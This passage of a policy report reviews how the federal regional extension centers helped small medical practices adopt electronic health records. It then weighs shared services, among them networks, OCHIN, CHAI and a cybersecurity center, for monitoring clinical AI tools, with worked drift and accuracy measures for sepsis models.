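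Doctors were less critical of vendors than center staff were. In the evaluation's telephone survey, 85 percent of participants had received help from their vendor, and most doctors who got such help, including nonparticipants, felt that it met their needs. Center staff may have been more critical because they heard mainly from clients in trouble. The survey shows no sign that the centers made vendor contracts easier to negotiate. Among doctors with newer EHRs, 20 percent of participants and 18 percent of nonparticipants found it hard to negotiate a contract, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

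Trouble with certification returned when the government updated its standards for 2014. HealthLeaders' *RECs Won't Finish Mission Without More Funding* (2014) quotes Ryan Sandefer, a health informatics researcher who worked with the Minnesota and North Dakota center. He said that 3,000 vendors had products certified for the first stage of meaningful use, but fewer than 100 had certified for the second. The 3,000 probably refers to products, since it is far above the other count of vendors. Many small hospitals could only wait for their vendor to catch up.

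### Recruiting before the money arrived

The payment terms were hardest on the fourteen centers that were new organizations. After a modest fixed grant, a center earned money only as its clients reached milestones, so it had to find and persuade doctors before it was paid for any of them. Established organizations could draw on their own funds. Some new ones recruited on a small scale until the first payments came in, and others took out bank loans and repaid them later. Farrar and colleagues report that some centers also paid their subcontractors by milestone, which passed the shortage on to organizations that also had little cash.

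The main problem was delay. Bobby Gladd, who had worked for the Nevada and Utah center, told HealthLeaders that the centers spent their first year arranging contracts and their second recruiting, which left about two years for work in the practices. Much of the federal office's online library was also unfinished when the centers began recruiting, so many centers wrote their own marketing and outreach material.

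Some centers had also promised to enroll more clients than existed. The program was for independent practices, and hospitals were buying those practices. Pennsylvania's center set a target of 8,700 clinicians but learned after winning its grant that three health systems owned 57 percent of the potential clients. It cut the target to 5,000 with the federal office's agreement. In New Hampshire, interviewees estimated that hospitals or health systems owned 70 to 75 percent of practices, compared with about 10 percent in Maryland. A center in a state like New Hampshire had to enroll nearly every independent doctor to earn its grant.

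Late in the program, some centers still had unspent money. Healthcare Innovation's *State HIE Organizations Shift Gears as ONC Funding Dries Up* (2014) reports that the Kansas center still held more than $2 million of its $9.5 million grant in early 2014 and received an extra year to use it. Payment by milestone could leave centers with too little cash at the start and money left at the end for clients who had not yet qualified.

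### Subcontractors

In the survey of all centers, 27 said they passed more than a quarter of their grant to subcontractors that gave practices technical help. Many did so because doctors already trusted a medical society, hospital or consulting firm, and competing with it made little sense. California's center went furthest, contracting with ten local extension centers, which hired local partners to visit the practices.

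Centers that relied on subcontractors often recruited quickly, but the quality of help varied among subcontractors. Managers did not always learn in time that a subcontractor was falling behind, although the center remained responsible for the result. Centers responded with shared methods, joint staff meetings and closer tracking of progress, and interviewees thought these measures helped. Three of the 17 centers ended or merged several of their subcontracts. Some subcontractors were resellers, firms authorized to sell a particular EHR, which is hard to reconcile with the neutrality that many centers promised their clients.

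Subcontracting also helps explain why fewer than half of participants in the telephone survey remembered getting help from an extension center. One staff member said that clients remembered the subcontractor, "so there's no loyalty there." This did little harm while the grants lasted, because a center was paid for a client whether or not the client knew its name. But when the contracts ended, subcontractors were free to sell their services to the same practices, and the center had few relationships of its own with them.

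### Centers that also reviewed doctors' care

Fourteen long-established organizations ran a center while also serving Medicare as Quality Improvement Organizations. In the second role, they checked whether doctors were giving Medicare patients unnecessary care and investigated patients' complaints. A reviewer that takes fees from the doctors it reviews may seem to have a reason to be lenient, so Medicare required any such organization that accepted money from doctors to take steps against the conflict of interest.

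These centers responded by charging nothing and keeping lengthy records of their dealings with each practice. One staff member said that all of the center's clients had become "conflicted" for its Medicare work, and called the situation a nightmare. The complaint was about paperwork and appearances, not about any review that had gone wrong. The double role also had advantages, since these organizations already knew many local doctors from earlier projects and could recruit from their client lists.

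The ban on fees made little difference to them while the grants lasted, when two thirds of all centers charged nothing anyway. It mattered more afterward, because fees were the most obvious replacement for federal money. Some of these organizations decided to stop helping practices with EHRs once their grants ran out.

### After the grants

From 2013 the federal office let centers apply for time beyond the original four years, but only to spend what remained of their grants, and some kept operating this way until 2016. According to the American Institutes for Research, 22 centers (36 percent) had secured money to continue after the grant. Others planned to charge specialists, large medical groups or insurers, and a few considered cooperatives in which similar practices would pool money to pay for help.

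Hardly anyone expected small practices to pay for the centers' help. Doctors had accepted it because it led to an incentive payment, and without that payment they had much less reason to buy it. Centers that had charged fees from the beginning thought their clients would be easier to keep, but they had doubts too. The centers were also shrinking as experienced staff left for hospitals, health systems and vendors. One staff member guessed that the state had more than 200 health IT consulting firms, all of them now competitors.

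Public forecasts were more optimistic, but they came from the centers and the federal office, which both had a stake in the answer. Health Data Management's *Regional Extension Centers Vow to Stay in Operation* describes a survey of 37 centers by HIMSS, a health IT association, in the winter of 2013–14. Eighty-five percent of respondents did not expect to close, although 28 percent said their federal money ran out before the end of February 2014. Nearly half reported state funding. Health IT Caucus' *As funding ends Regional Extension Centers adjust business models* (2016) gives the federal office's estimate that 90 percent of the centers would continue operating.

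Several centers closed. Contexture's *Arizona REC Winding Down and Will Close June 5, 2016* (2016) announced that the Arizona center would close after receiving $11.5 million and meeting 90 percent of its goal for primary care. Health IT Answers' *Regional Extension Centers Closing* reports that the Minnesota and North Dakota program finished in April 2016 after working with 662 clinics and 121 small hospitals. Subsidized help for practices in Massachusetts ended the same month, according to MeHI's *Regional Extension Center*.

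Where the work continued, another public body usually paid for it. The California Department of Health Care Services' *California Technical Assistance Program* describes a successor that started in November 2015 with $37.5 million in federal and state funds. It offered free help to another 7,500 professionals, with an emphasis on solo doctors and specialists. The funding came to $5,000 per professional, which was also the most a center could earn per clinician under the original program. In Oklahoma, center advisers joined a heart-health project and visited practices to help them record and report data on their patients' care (*Disseminating, implementing, and evaluating patient-centered outcomes to improve cardiovascular care* sets out the plan).

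The Georgia center survived by changing its task. Health Data Management's *Regional extension centers help providers prep for MACRA* reports that it used state money to help doctors who treated Medicaid patients. It then became a subcontractor to the state's Quality Improvement Organization, preparing small practices for a new Medicare payment system that rewarded quality. The center had helped more than 4,000 clinicians reach meaningful use. By its first spring on the new work, it had reached hundreds through conferences and web seminars but had served only about 50. An organization could therefore survive, and count toward the 90 percent, while giving small practices far less help than before.

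### Whether small practices fell behind

Small practices did not go back to paper. Rittenhouse, Wiley and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Use And Medical Home Functionality In Primary Care Practice*, found that 95 percent of family medicine practices used an EHR in 2018. The centers' staff had feared a different problem, that practices would stall. They thought many clients would need help with the second and third stages of meaningful use that they could not afford, and that others would never finish even the first.

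Some evidence suggests they were right. Sandefer's research found that by the summer of 2013, only 3 percent of the rural and critical access hospitals that could have qualified for a second year of the first stage had done so, compared with 20 percent of rural hospitals outside the critical access category. A second-year claim had to cover a full year instead of 90 days, so some of these hospitals may still have been collecting their data.

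A study of health centers and small practices in Michigan suggests why practices might stall. According to Health Data Management's *Low-Resource Practices Face Meaningful Use Challenges*, practices outside larger systems lacked the expertise, money and leverage with vendors to sustain meaningful use. Rural practices were worse off. HealthExec's *Rural providers face unique MU challenges* adds that they lacked reliable internet connections and had no access to consultants on security, software and training. The researchers thought continued support from the extension centers could help.

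None of this proves that closing the centers held practices back. Proving it would require comparing practices that lost their center with similar practices that kept one. *The impact of county-level factors on meaningful use of electronic health records* notes that studies of health IT in primary care typically measure whether providers adopt an EHR, not how fully they use it. Sandefer's figures date from when the centers were still open. They fit the staff's prediction, but they would also fit if the program's later requirements were too much trouble for a small organization.

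### Paid for adoption

The first stage of meaningful use focused on recording and sharing data, the second on better clinical processes, and the third on better outcomes. Centers received their last installment at the first stage. Doctors at that stage had to report six quality measures but did not have to score well on any of them. They also had to turn on some safety features, such as automatic warnings about drug interactions and allergies, but a center's payment did not depend on whether doctors heeded the warnings.

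Gladd called this "one and done" because the centers had enough time and money to get a practice through its first year, and then moved on. The Graham Center (2011), a family medicine research group, saw the problem early and argued that the centers should help practices use their EHRs to improve care, especially for chronic illnesses such as diabetes, as well as install them. The New York City results also suggest that installation was not enough, since care improved only among practices that had many visits.

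The 2014 telephone survey gives mixed evidence on whether the help led to wider changes. Thirty-eight percent of participants belonged to a program that paid doctors for performance, compared with 29 percent of nonparticipants. Participants were not clearly more likely to have joined an accountable care organization, in which doctors and hospitals share responsibility for a group of patients, or to work in a medical home, a practice organized around coordinating each patient's care. Some participants may also have joined these programs before they met anyone from a center.

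Starting with adoption was still reasonable. A practice can't improve its use of a system it doesn't have, and it is much easier for an official to confirm that a doctor has an EHR than that the doctor's patients are healthier. The program's defenders can also say that it was temporary, with a fixed grant and a stated goal. ONC (2014), the federal office that ran the program, announced that September that it had met the goal. HHS OIG's *The Regional Extension Center Programs in Texas Met the Scope of Services* found that the Texas centers had delivered what their agreements required. It would be unfair to fault the centers for not doing work they weren't paid to do.

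ONC's *Regional Extension Centers* (2016) goes further and credits the centers with a key part in the country's move to electronic records. But it misstates its main evidence. It says that centers had assisted 68 percent of the professionals who received payments, while the evaluation had found that 68 percent of the physicians who enrolled received a payment.

The claim that the job was finished is harder to accept. The centers had enrolled over 150,000 clinicians by the time they met the target, so roughly a third of their clients had not yet reached even the first stage. The federal office had told Congress that the centers were well placed to help with the second and third stages, according to InformationWeek's *HHS Expands Health IT Regional Extension Centers' Mission*. In 2014, Karen DeSalvo, who then led the office, said of the centers, "I don't think our work is done." The centers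 were modeled on the agricultural extension service, which still had about 2,900 local offices a century after Congress created it.

The defense therefore holds for the work the grants funded, which was helping small practices adopt an EHR and start using it. But the later stages were part of the same federal plan, and in 2016 the American Institutes for Research recommended that future programs combine payments with hands-on help through the third stage. By then the federal grants were ending, and small practices that wanted such help had to rely on their states to pay for it.

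## Shared services that already support small organizations

Several organizations already help small health care providers with AI, and some of them are older than the AI tools now in use. Most give advice or supply tools. The clearest example of a shared service that monitors its members' systems comes from cybersecurity.

| Service | Whom it serves | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Health AI Partnership's Practice Network | Five health care organizations in 2024–25 | Advice, with some tools |
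| Health center controlled networks | Over 1,300 community health centers | Advice and tools |
| OCHIN | Over 300 health care organizations | Advice and tools, including a shared EHR |
| Telehealth resource centers | Providers setting up remote care | Advice |
| Coalition for Health AI's partnership | Community health centers | Advice and tools, with monitoring planned |
| MS-ISAC (cybersecurity) | State and local governments | Watching, as well as advice and tools |

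### A proposal modeled on the extension centers

The Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems and other organizations coordinated from Duke University, writes guidance on using AI in health care. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the partnership's plan for a publicly funded hub-and-spoke network, in which expert organizations (hubs) support less equipped ones (spokes). The spokes would include community health centers, critical access hospitals and Indian Health Service facilities. The hubs could be hospitals with AI teams, universities, insurers, technology companies, or law and consulting firms.

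A coordinating center with federal or state funding would match spokes to hubs. If a community hospital wanted a sepsis tool, for instance, the center might connect it with a hospital that already used one and a lawyer to review the contract. Hubs could specialize in one type of tool or clinic, and a spoke that gained enough experience could become a hub.

Gulamali and colleagues list monitoring among the services a hub could offer, but they leave much of the work to the spoke. They recommend that each spoke keep a team with a project manager, computer staff, analysts who check for drift, a clinician who champions the tool, and a senior executive. Some of these people could come from a hub or an outside firm, which matters a great deal to the 20-bed hospital because it has no analyst of its own for a hub to train. If a hub lends it an analyst for as long as the sepsis tool runs, the hub is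 monitoring the tool.

Monitoring deployed AI takes a lot of work. Staff at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation monitor incoming data continuously, compare each model's accuracy with its original results at regular intervals, and review outcomes twice a year for most tools, according to *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025).

The institute's staff also look for problems before a launch. One of their models, which predicts sepsis in children, scored 0.86 on past records, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then ran it in a two-month silent trial, in which its predictions did not affect care. It produced 30 alarms a day instead of the expected two, and flagged almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival. The cause was label leakage, meaning the data used to build the model contained clues to the answer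 that would not be available when it made real predictions. Staff at a small hospital would notice the extra alarms but would need a specialist to find the cause.

The case for public funding relies heavily on two precedents. Gulamali and colleagues cite the extension centers' 31-point gap in EHR adoption and conclude that payments alone could not have spread EHRs everywhere. That gap probably overstates the centers' effect.

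The other precedent is telehealth. The share of physicians whose practices offered it rose from 25.1 percent in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2022. Federally funded resource centers helped providers set it up during those years, but the pandemic also kept patients at home and Medicare relaxed its payment rules. Gulamali and colleagues credit the combination of help, infrastructure and payment, which is more plausible than a large effect from the centers alone.

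The plan avoids one mistake of the HITECH program because it would judge hubs on whether clinics use AI safely and effectively, not on how many adopt it. Several of its authors work for organizations that could become hubs and benefit from the funding, including Epic, OCHIN and the law firm DLA Piper.

### Five organizations in one year

The partnership has tested a small version of the plan with philanthropic money. Its Practice Network gave four community health centers and one community hospital free help for 12 months, starting in August 2024. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) names the participants, and Balu and Hasan list the tools.

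| Participant | Location | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| North Country HealthCare | Flagstaff, Arizona | AI note-taker |
| Health Center of Southeast Texas | Cleveland, Texas | AI note-taker |
| San Ysidro Health | San Diego, California | Screening for diabetic eye disease |
| Community-University Health Care Center | Minneapolis, Minnesota | Epic's prediction of missed appointments |
| WakeMed | Raleigh, North Carolina | Second version of Epic's sepsis model |

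Each participant had a mentor and a project plan, which ran from choosing a problem through monitoring the tool and eventually updating or retiring it. Participants also had a library of templates and office hours with outside experts, who covered regulation, liability, contracts and data governance. One set of office hours introduced Seismometer, a free program from Epic for evaluating models. This support consisted of advice and a few tools, so participants still had to do the monitoring themselves.

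About 12 percent of San Ysidro Health's patients have diabetes, which can damage the retina without symptoms, and only 47 percent of those patients were getting the eye screening they needed. With AI, San Ysidro's primary care clinics could screen patients without sending them to a specialist. An earlier attempt to use AI had failed. "It wasn't the vendor, it was us," Sonia Tucker, a vice president there, told the forum that Stewart covered. Before trying again, the organization had to persuade its chief executive and set up rules for its data and AI.

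North Country, which runs 13 clinics across northern Arizona, had more basic problems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*, its clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost every day. Its EHR vendor was withdrawing the product, and replacing it would take about a year. Its chief information officer and compliance director both left during the program. It planned to start testing its note-taker at one clinic in May, nine months into the 12-month program. A mentor can do little about a bad connection or a vacant job, so a monitoring service that relies on regular data from clinics like these should expect gaps.

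An independent evaluation was still under way when Gulamali and colleagues published their article, and they had no findings to report. Until results appear, the evidence is limited to accounts like these and comments from participants. The comments that Balu and Hasan quote are positive, as is usual when a program's organizers choose them. Participants mention better governance and more confidence but don't mention patients. Ten months into the program, Balu and Hasan still listed the ability to monitor and maintain AI among the needs of small organizations.

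The pilot was also very small. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centers and 6,200 hospitals in the United States. Mark Sendak, who helps lead the partnership, told Fierce Healthcare that at least 90 to 95 percent of these organizations lack the expertise and infrastructure for AI. The Practice Network would need more than a thousand years to reach those organizations at its pace of five a year.

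### Whether help should come before rules

Gulamali and colleagues also argue that governments should give small organizations substantial help before imposing complex duties, because enforcing compliance first widens the divide between rich and poor providers. Suppose a law required every hospital to test an AI tool on its own patients before using it. A university hospital could comply, but a critical access hospital could not, so it would have to do without the tool and its patients would lose any benefit. If the government first paid for help with testing, both hospitals could use the tool.

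The claim that small organizations cannot do the testing alone is well supported. According to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024), most organizations, even larger ones, may lack the staff and data to check carefully whether an AI tool worsens health inequities. Sendak told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that it probably makes little sense for some small providers to employ data scientists, who earn high salaries and bring in no revenue from patient care. Community health centers had a net margin of only 1.6 percent in 2023.

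The argument is weaker where it assumes that organizations unable to test AI will not use it. Many critical access hospitals already use predictive AI but do not report monitoring most of it. At North Country, many clinicians had started using free versions of ChatGPT and the note-taker Freed on their own. Jennifer Cortes, the physician who led the project there, wanted an official tool partly because colleagues would use AI anyway and somebody had to set limits.

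Patients are therefore already exposed to unmonitored systems, and the capacity to monitor them could take years to build. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge the dangers, which include excessive alerts, biased predictions and worse care. But they do not say how much capacity is needed before the rules begin, so delaying the rules until capacity is built could leave patients unprotected indefinitely.

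The difficulty of complying is a good reason to keep the early duties simple, but it doesn't justify having none. A supporter of the plan could argue that a rule doesn't protect anyone if nobody can follow it. A small clinic might ignore a testing requirement, or satisfy it with a form that contains little information about how the tool performs. It would also struggle to stop a doctor from opening a chatbot on a personal phone.

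The HITECH Act, the plan's main precedent, offered help alongside conditional payments and a fixed date for penalties, rather than building capacity first. A similar approach to AI could begin with duties that a 20-bed hospital can manage, such as keeping a list of its AI tools and reporting serious incidents. Fuller monitoring could become compulsory on a fixed date, provided a shared service was ready to do it.

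The right order also depends on the tool. Adopting a tool quickly brings patients its benefits sooner if it works but exposes them to harm if it doesn't. A doctor can correct an AI note-taker's draft before signing it, so a clinic might reasonably start using one while help is still being organized. A missed case of sepsis is much harder to correct, so the argument for requiring someone to monitor a sepsis detection tool from the first day is stronger.

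Sendak and colleagues note that a federal rule finalized in April 2024 made health care organizations liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI. A small hospital could therefore be liable for a fault it had no means of detecting. That risk strengthens the case for funding help quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving patients without a remedy.

### Networks that clinics already belong to

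Many clinics already belong to a health center controlled network, a group of community health centers that share help with information technology, so a public monitoring service would not have to recruit every clinic separately. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) requires each network to have at least ten participating centers and to be majority controlled by health centers. In August 2025, HRSA awarded more than $53 million to 52 networks, which support over 1,300 centers, according to HealthcareNOW Radio.

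The clinics control these networks, so trust should be easier to earn than it was for the extension centers. The networks' funding has also lasted longer. CCALAC's *HRSA Awards LA Health Centers $1.45 Million to Improve Patient Care* (2025) announced the Los Angeles network's fifth award in a row, but HRSA's three-year funding still depends on congressional appropriations.

The sums are modest. The Los Angeles network receives $1.45 million a year to support 46 health centers, or about $32,000 for each. That money has to cover help with all kinds of health technology and data. Even if the network spent all of it on AI, it could afford a small team shared by the 46 centers but not an analyst for each.

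For now, the networks' work on AI is mostly advice and tools. They can choose AI as one of their goals, but the reporting on it consists only of a yes-or-no question about whether a health center has used "safe and informed" AI practices, with a space to describe them. The answers might show which centers use AI, but not whether it works.

Iowa's network links 14 health centers and, through affiliated organizations, supports their EHRs and data analysis. In *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview published by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the network's technology director recalled that health centers had not known what questions to ask about AI. The network adapted checklists from CHAI, an industry group that writes guidelines, into playbooks that each center could fit to its own staff, since one person in a small center may do several jobs. It also plans to test tools at a few centers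 before spreading the ones that work. Many centers are already adopting AI note-takers on their own.

South Carolina's network has gone further and supplies a model itself. Center for Care Innovations' *Predict. Prevent. Perform* describes the launch of its AI-powered "Quality Risk Model" for community health centers. A network that provides a model is well placed to get the data needed to monitor it, but it also has an interest in finding that the model works. Extension centers faced a similar conflict of interest when their subcontractors sold particular EHRs. An outside check would be useful even if the network does the routine monitoring.

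OCHIN may be the best placed of these organizations to monitor AI at many clinics, because it already runs a shared version of Epic's EHR for its members. *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025) reports that the nonprofit serves a third of the nation's federally qualified health centers and more than 300 organizations in 44 states. If the shared system holds both risk scores and diagnoses from its members, OCHIN's staff could compare a tool's performance across clinics without first persuading each clinic to send its data elsewhere.

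OCHIN's staff also support clinics that use other software. Its health center network covers six different EHRs and has more than 50 staff working on the federally funded program, according to OCHIN (2025). These staff give direct technical help, run webinars and write guides. OCHIN (2026) describes helping Signature Health in Ohio, which treats about 30,000 patients, adopt AI to reduce the time clinicians spend on paperwork.

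Stoll's presentation lists "continuously monitor AI solutions" among the lessons OCHIN has learned, but does not explain who does the monitoring or what happens when a tool fails. The shared EHR would make monitoring easier but does not guarantee that anyone does it. If OCHIN does the monitoring, it would, like South Carolina's network, be checking tools that it had helped its members adopt.

The telehealth resource centers have the narrower job of providing education and resources to clinics that want to see patients remotely. HRSA funds 12 regional and two national centers. Gulamali and colleagues treat them as a model for AI hubs, but they are a better model for giving advice than for continuous monitoring.

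Telestroke programs, another kind of remote care, offer a closer comparison. Sendak and colleagues mention that these programs extend the expertise of stroke centers to rural hospitals. A distant specialist can examine a patient by video and advise on treatment while the patient is still in the emergency room, so the rural hospital does not have to train its own specialist. A monitoring hub could similarly interpret a hospital's results for it instead of teaching its staff to do so.

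### From playbooks to monitoring

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has proposed turning the existing networks into hubs for AI. It announced a partnership with the National Association of Community Health Centers in August 2025. The two organizations planned to survey health centers about their use of AI, write playbooks and develop courses for clinic leaders and staff. CHAI would also certify companies that want to sell AI to health centers.

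The most ambitious part of the plan is to support clinics after they buy an AI system. Fierce Healthcare reports that CHAI wants health center controlled networks and state primary care associations to give clinics a shared technical base for training, validating and monitoring models. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compared this to the way clinics already share an EHR through OCHIN. CHAI would also vet companies to monitor and maintain the clinics' systems. If this works, clinics would get monitoring without a new public agency.

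The arrangement would need safeguards. CHAI's members include companies that sell AI, and its plan relies on some companies to check systems that others sell. Anderson also said that sellers have a reason to work with health centers because they want new kinds of data, and that he had discussed discounts with them. A clinic with almost no profit margin may find a discount hard to refuse, even if the seller wants access to its patients' records in return.

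The guidance health centers received the following summer was more modest. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation to New York's network, offers free worksheets, contract terms and a tool for rating risk. It suggests exploring shared services with other clinics, but its starting steps for managing an AI tool tell the clinic to set up its own performance alerts, create an incident reporting process and decide when to retire the tool. The presentation also notes that health centers have limited data infrastructure, overstretched compliance teams and high staff turnover.

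These materials are still useful, even though they don't replace a person reading the alerts. A template can save a clinic weeks of work, and a standard list of questions may lead several clinics to ask a seller for the same information. Common records would also help a monitoring service later by showing which tools each clinic used and who was responsible for them.

### A cybersecurity center that watches

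The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reads alerts on behalf of state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. By 2025 it had roughly 18,000 members, including cities, counties, school districts and public hospitals. Basic membership was free because the federal government helped pay for it.

MS-ISAC's main monitoring service uses a sensor called Albert, which sits on a member's network and compares traffic with signatures, the recognizable traces of known threats. Analysts working around the clock review the alerts and contact the member if one looks serious. MS-ISAC also offers a service that blocks members' computers from connecting to websites known to be harmful. Many members used only the free services, and a sensor often cost extra, so the number of members doesn't show how many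 networks were monitored.

This is a large change for a county with one computer technician. The technician does not have to study every new form of attack or watch a dashboard overnight, but still has to answer the phone and repair the affected machine. The damage the service prevents is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a blocked attack would have done. A monitoring service for AI would have the same problem whenever it caught a failing tool early.

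AI performance is also harder to monitor than network traffic. The signature of an attack on one county will often identify the same attack on another, and an analyst can recognize it without knowing much about either county. A drop in a sepsis tool's accuracy has no such signature. To detect it, the service needs to know which patients actually had sepsis, and the cause may be specific to one hospital. The closest parallel to a repeated network attack is a faulty software update that affects every hospital using the same tool. If the service found the fault in the first hospital's results, it could warn the others the same day.

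MS-ISAC also shows how vulnerable a free service is to changes in federal policy. In March 2025 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which funded MS-ISAC, cut about $10 million from its support for the Center for Internet Security. The remaining agreement ended on September 30, 2025, and MS-ISAC moved to paid membership. The agency said it would support state and local governments directly, through grants, free tools and its own experts.

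Fees are hardest on the members with the least money, who often have nobody else to watch their networks. The extension centers faced the same difficulty when their grants ended, but a practice that lost its adviser still had its EHR. A town that gives up its sensor loses protection immediately and may not learn what it missed until an attack succeeds.

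## How a shared service would measure performance at many sites

To judge a sepsis score, a monitoring service has to find out what later happened to the patient, and it has to do this the same way at every hospital.

### One record for each score

The hospital would log five things each time the tool produces a score.

| What the hospital logs | Example | Why the service needs it |
|---|---|---|
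| Inputs | Heart rate 118, lactate result missing | To spot broken data feeds and changes in the patients |
| Output | Score of 31 at 2:15 p.m. | To calculate accuracy |
| Version and settings | Version 2, tuned in March, alerts above 30 | To tell an update from a change in the patients |
| User action | Doctor ordered antibiotics at 2:40 p.m. | To see whether staff respond, and whether treatment changed the outcome |
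| Outcome | Met the definition of sepsis at 6 p.m. | To provide ground truth |

The service then has to put these records into a common format. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records, provides one for some of them. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets language models read patients' records. Most of its data arrives in FHIR, but referral records and information about organ transplants arrive in other formats.

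Sites that share a data format also need a shared definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition at four large US health systems when they tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. They counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. The patient had sepsis if organ function also worsened by a set amount around that time. A program can find these events in the records, so nobody at a small hospital would have to read every chart, but errors in the records would carry over into the ground truth.

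The hospitals must also calculate sensitivity in the same way. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the tool flagged 60 percent of sepsis patients at some point before they met the definition of sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 25 percent when they counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. Two hospitals with identical tools and patients could therefore report sensitivities of 60 and 25 percent because they used different counting methods.

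Sites using the same version number can be running different models. Each of the four sites using "version 2" had tuned it on its own past patients before launch, so the models differed somewhat. To catch 60 percent of cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A log that omits the local tuning and threshold would make the four models look identical.

The service also has to state which patients it excludes. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis definition within their first hour and had no blood count yet. A service with the same rule would never count these patients as missed, and they made up between 9.8 and 30.1 percent of sepsis patients, depending on the site.

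### What Stanford checks

Stanford Health Care has one of the most fully described monitoring programs. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide its work into system integrity (whether the software runs and gets the right data), performance (whether its output is accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits patients and clinicians). Each tool has a monitoring plan that sets out what staff measure, when they review it, who must act if a figure changes, and how.

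ChatEHR, for example, runs seven automated tasks, including one that finds patients who may be suitable for hospice care. To monitor system integrity, the software logs errors and response times, and staff periodically re-extract some test patients' records to check for changes. Staff also rerun a task's test set whenever the developer updates or retires the language model that the task uses.

To measure performance, clinicians report whether they agree with the tool's suggestions. They agreed with 81 percent of the hospice suggestions they reviewed and 77.9 percent of those for joint care by surgeons and hospital physicians. These figures resemble positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who belong in the group, but they don't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. To measure impact, staff track what happens next. Clinicians' confirmed hospice candidates were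 referred to inpatient hospice care in 20 percent of cases.

Even Stanford has gaps. Some of the tasks have no performance figure, because they went into use before the software consistently collected clinicians' feedback.

The program depends on many specialists. Its software engineers, product managers and data scientists work in the IT department alongside the people who run the network and the EHR, and faculty and students advise them. The article on ChatEHR has 57 authors. Stanford also has a chief data scientist, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Other large centers do much less. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* quotes an informatics chief at a major academic hospital who recalled in an interview that five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything,"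 and that the first improvement was a yearly check.

A remote service could take over much of this work, though not all of it.

| Stanford's category | What the service could do for the sepsis tool | What the hospital would still do |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Count the scores and missing inputs each day | Repair the connection |
| Performance | Calculate drift and accuracy, and compare hospitals | Read the charts of doubtful cases |
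| Impact | Measure the time from alert to antibiotics | Find out why staff ignore alerts, and change the routine |

*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, says some organizations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. A shared service could supply the data scientist that the 20-bed hospital lacks. The hospital would still have to name a nurse or doctor to answer the service's calls, and its one IT person would still have to fix the data feed.

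### Measuring drift and accuracy

The service can check inputs immediately, because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how patients fall into groups now with how they did in a baseline period:

PSI = Σ (now − baseline) × ln(now ÷ baseline)

The sum runs over the groups, and "now" and "baseline" are the shares of patients in each group. Suppose lactate, a blood test used to assess sepsis, was missing for 20 percent of patients last year and is missing for 40 percent now. The PSI is 0.2 × ln(2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.75), or about 0.20. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a PSI above 0.25 as an example of an alarm rule, so this doubling would not trigger the alarm.

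Another measure, the standardized mean difference, divides the change in an input's average by its typical spread. For the missing lactate results it is about 0.45. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) treated any value of 0.1 or more as a large shift. A service would therefore ignore this change under one common rule and treat it as serious under another, and it has to choose its rule before it sees the data.

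Small hospitals also produce false signals. If a hospital admits 50 patients a month and the service sorts them into ten equal groups by age, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18. The index would pass 0.25 in nearly one month in five even if the mix of ages had not changed. The service could use fewer groups or combine several months, but it would then detect real changes later.

Once outcomes arrive, the service can calculate the tool's accuracy, including its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flagged) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who were true cases). IHI describes a model for predicting readmission after heart failure that ranked patients acceptably but was wrong about most of those it flagged. A care team would soon learn to ignore such a model, and a service that reported only the ranking score would miss the problem.

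Calibration compares the number of cases with the number the tool predicted:

Calibration ratio = observed cases ÷ sum of all predicted risks

If the risks for 50 patients add up to 4 and only 2 develop sepsis, the ratio is 0.5, and the tool is overstating risk by a factor of two. It may still rank patients well, in which case the hospital can correct the scores or raise the alert threshold instead of abandoning the tool. (This works only for tools whose scores are meant as probabilities.)

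The largest recent study of drift shows how easily these figures mislead. Kolla and colleagues examined a Veterans Health Administration algorithm that estimates each patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They used 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, positive predictive value among the highest-risk tenth of patients fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288.

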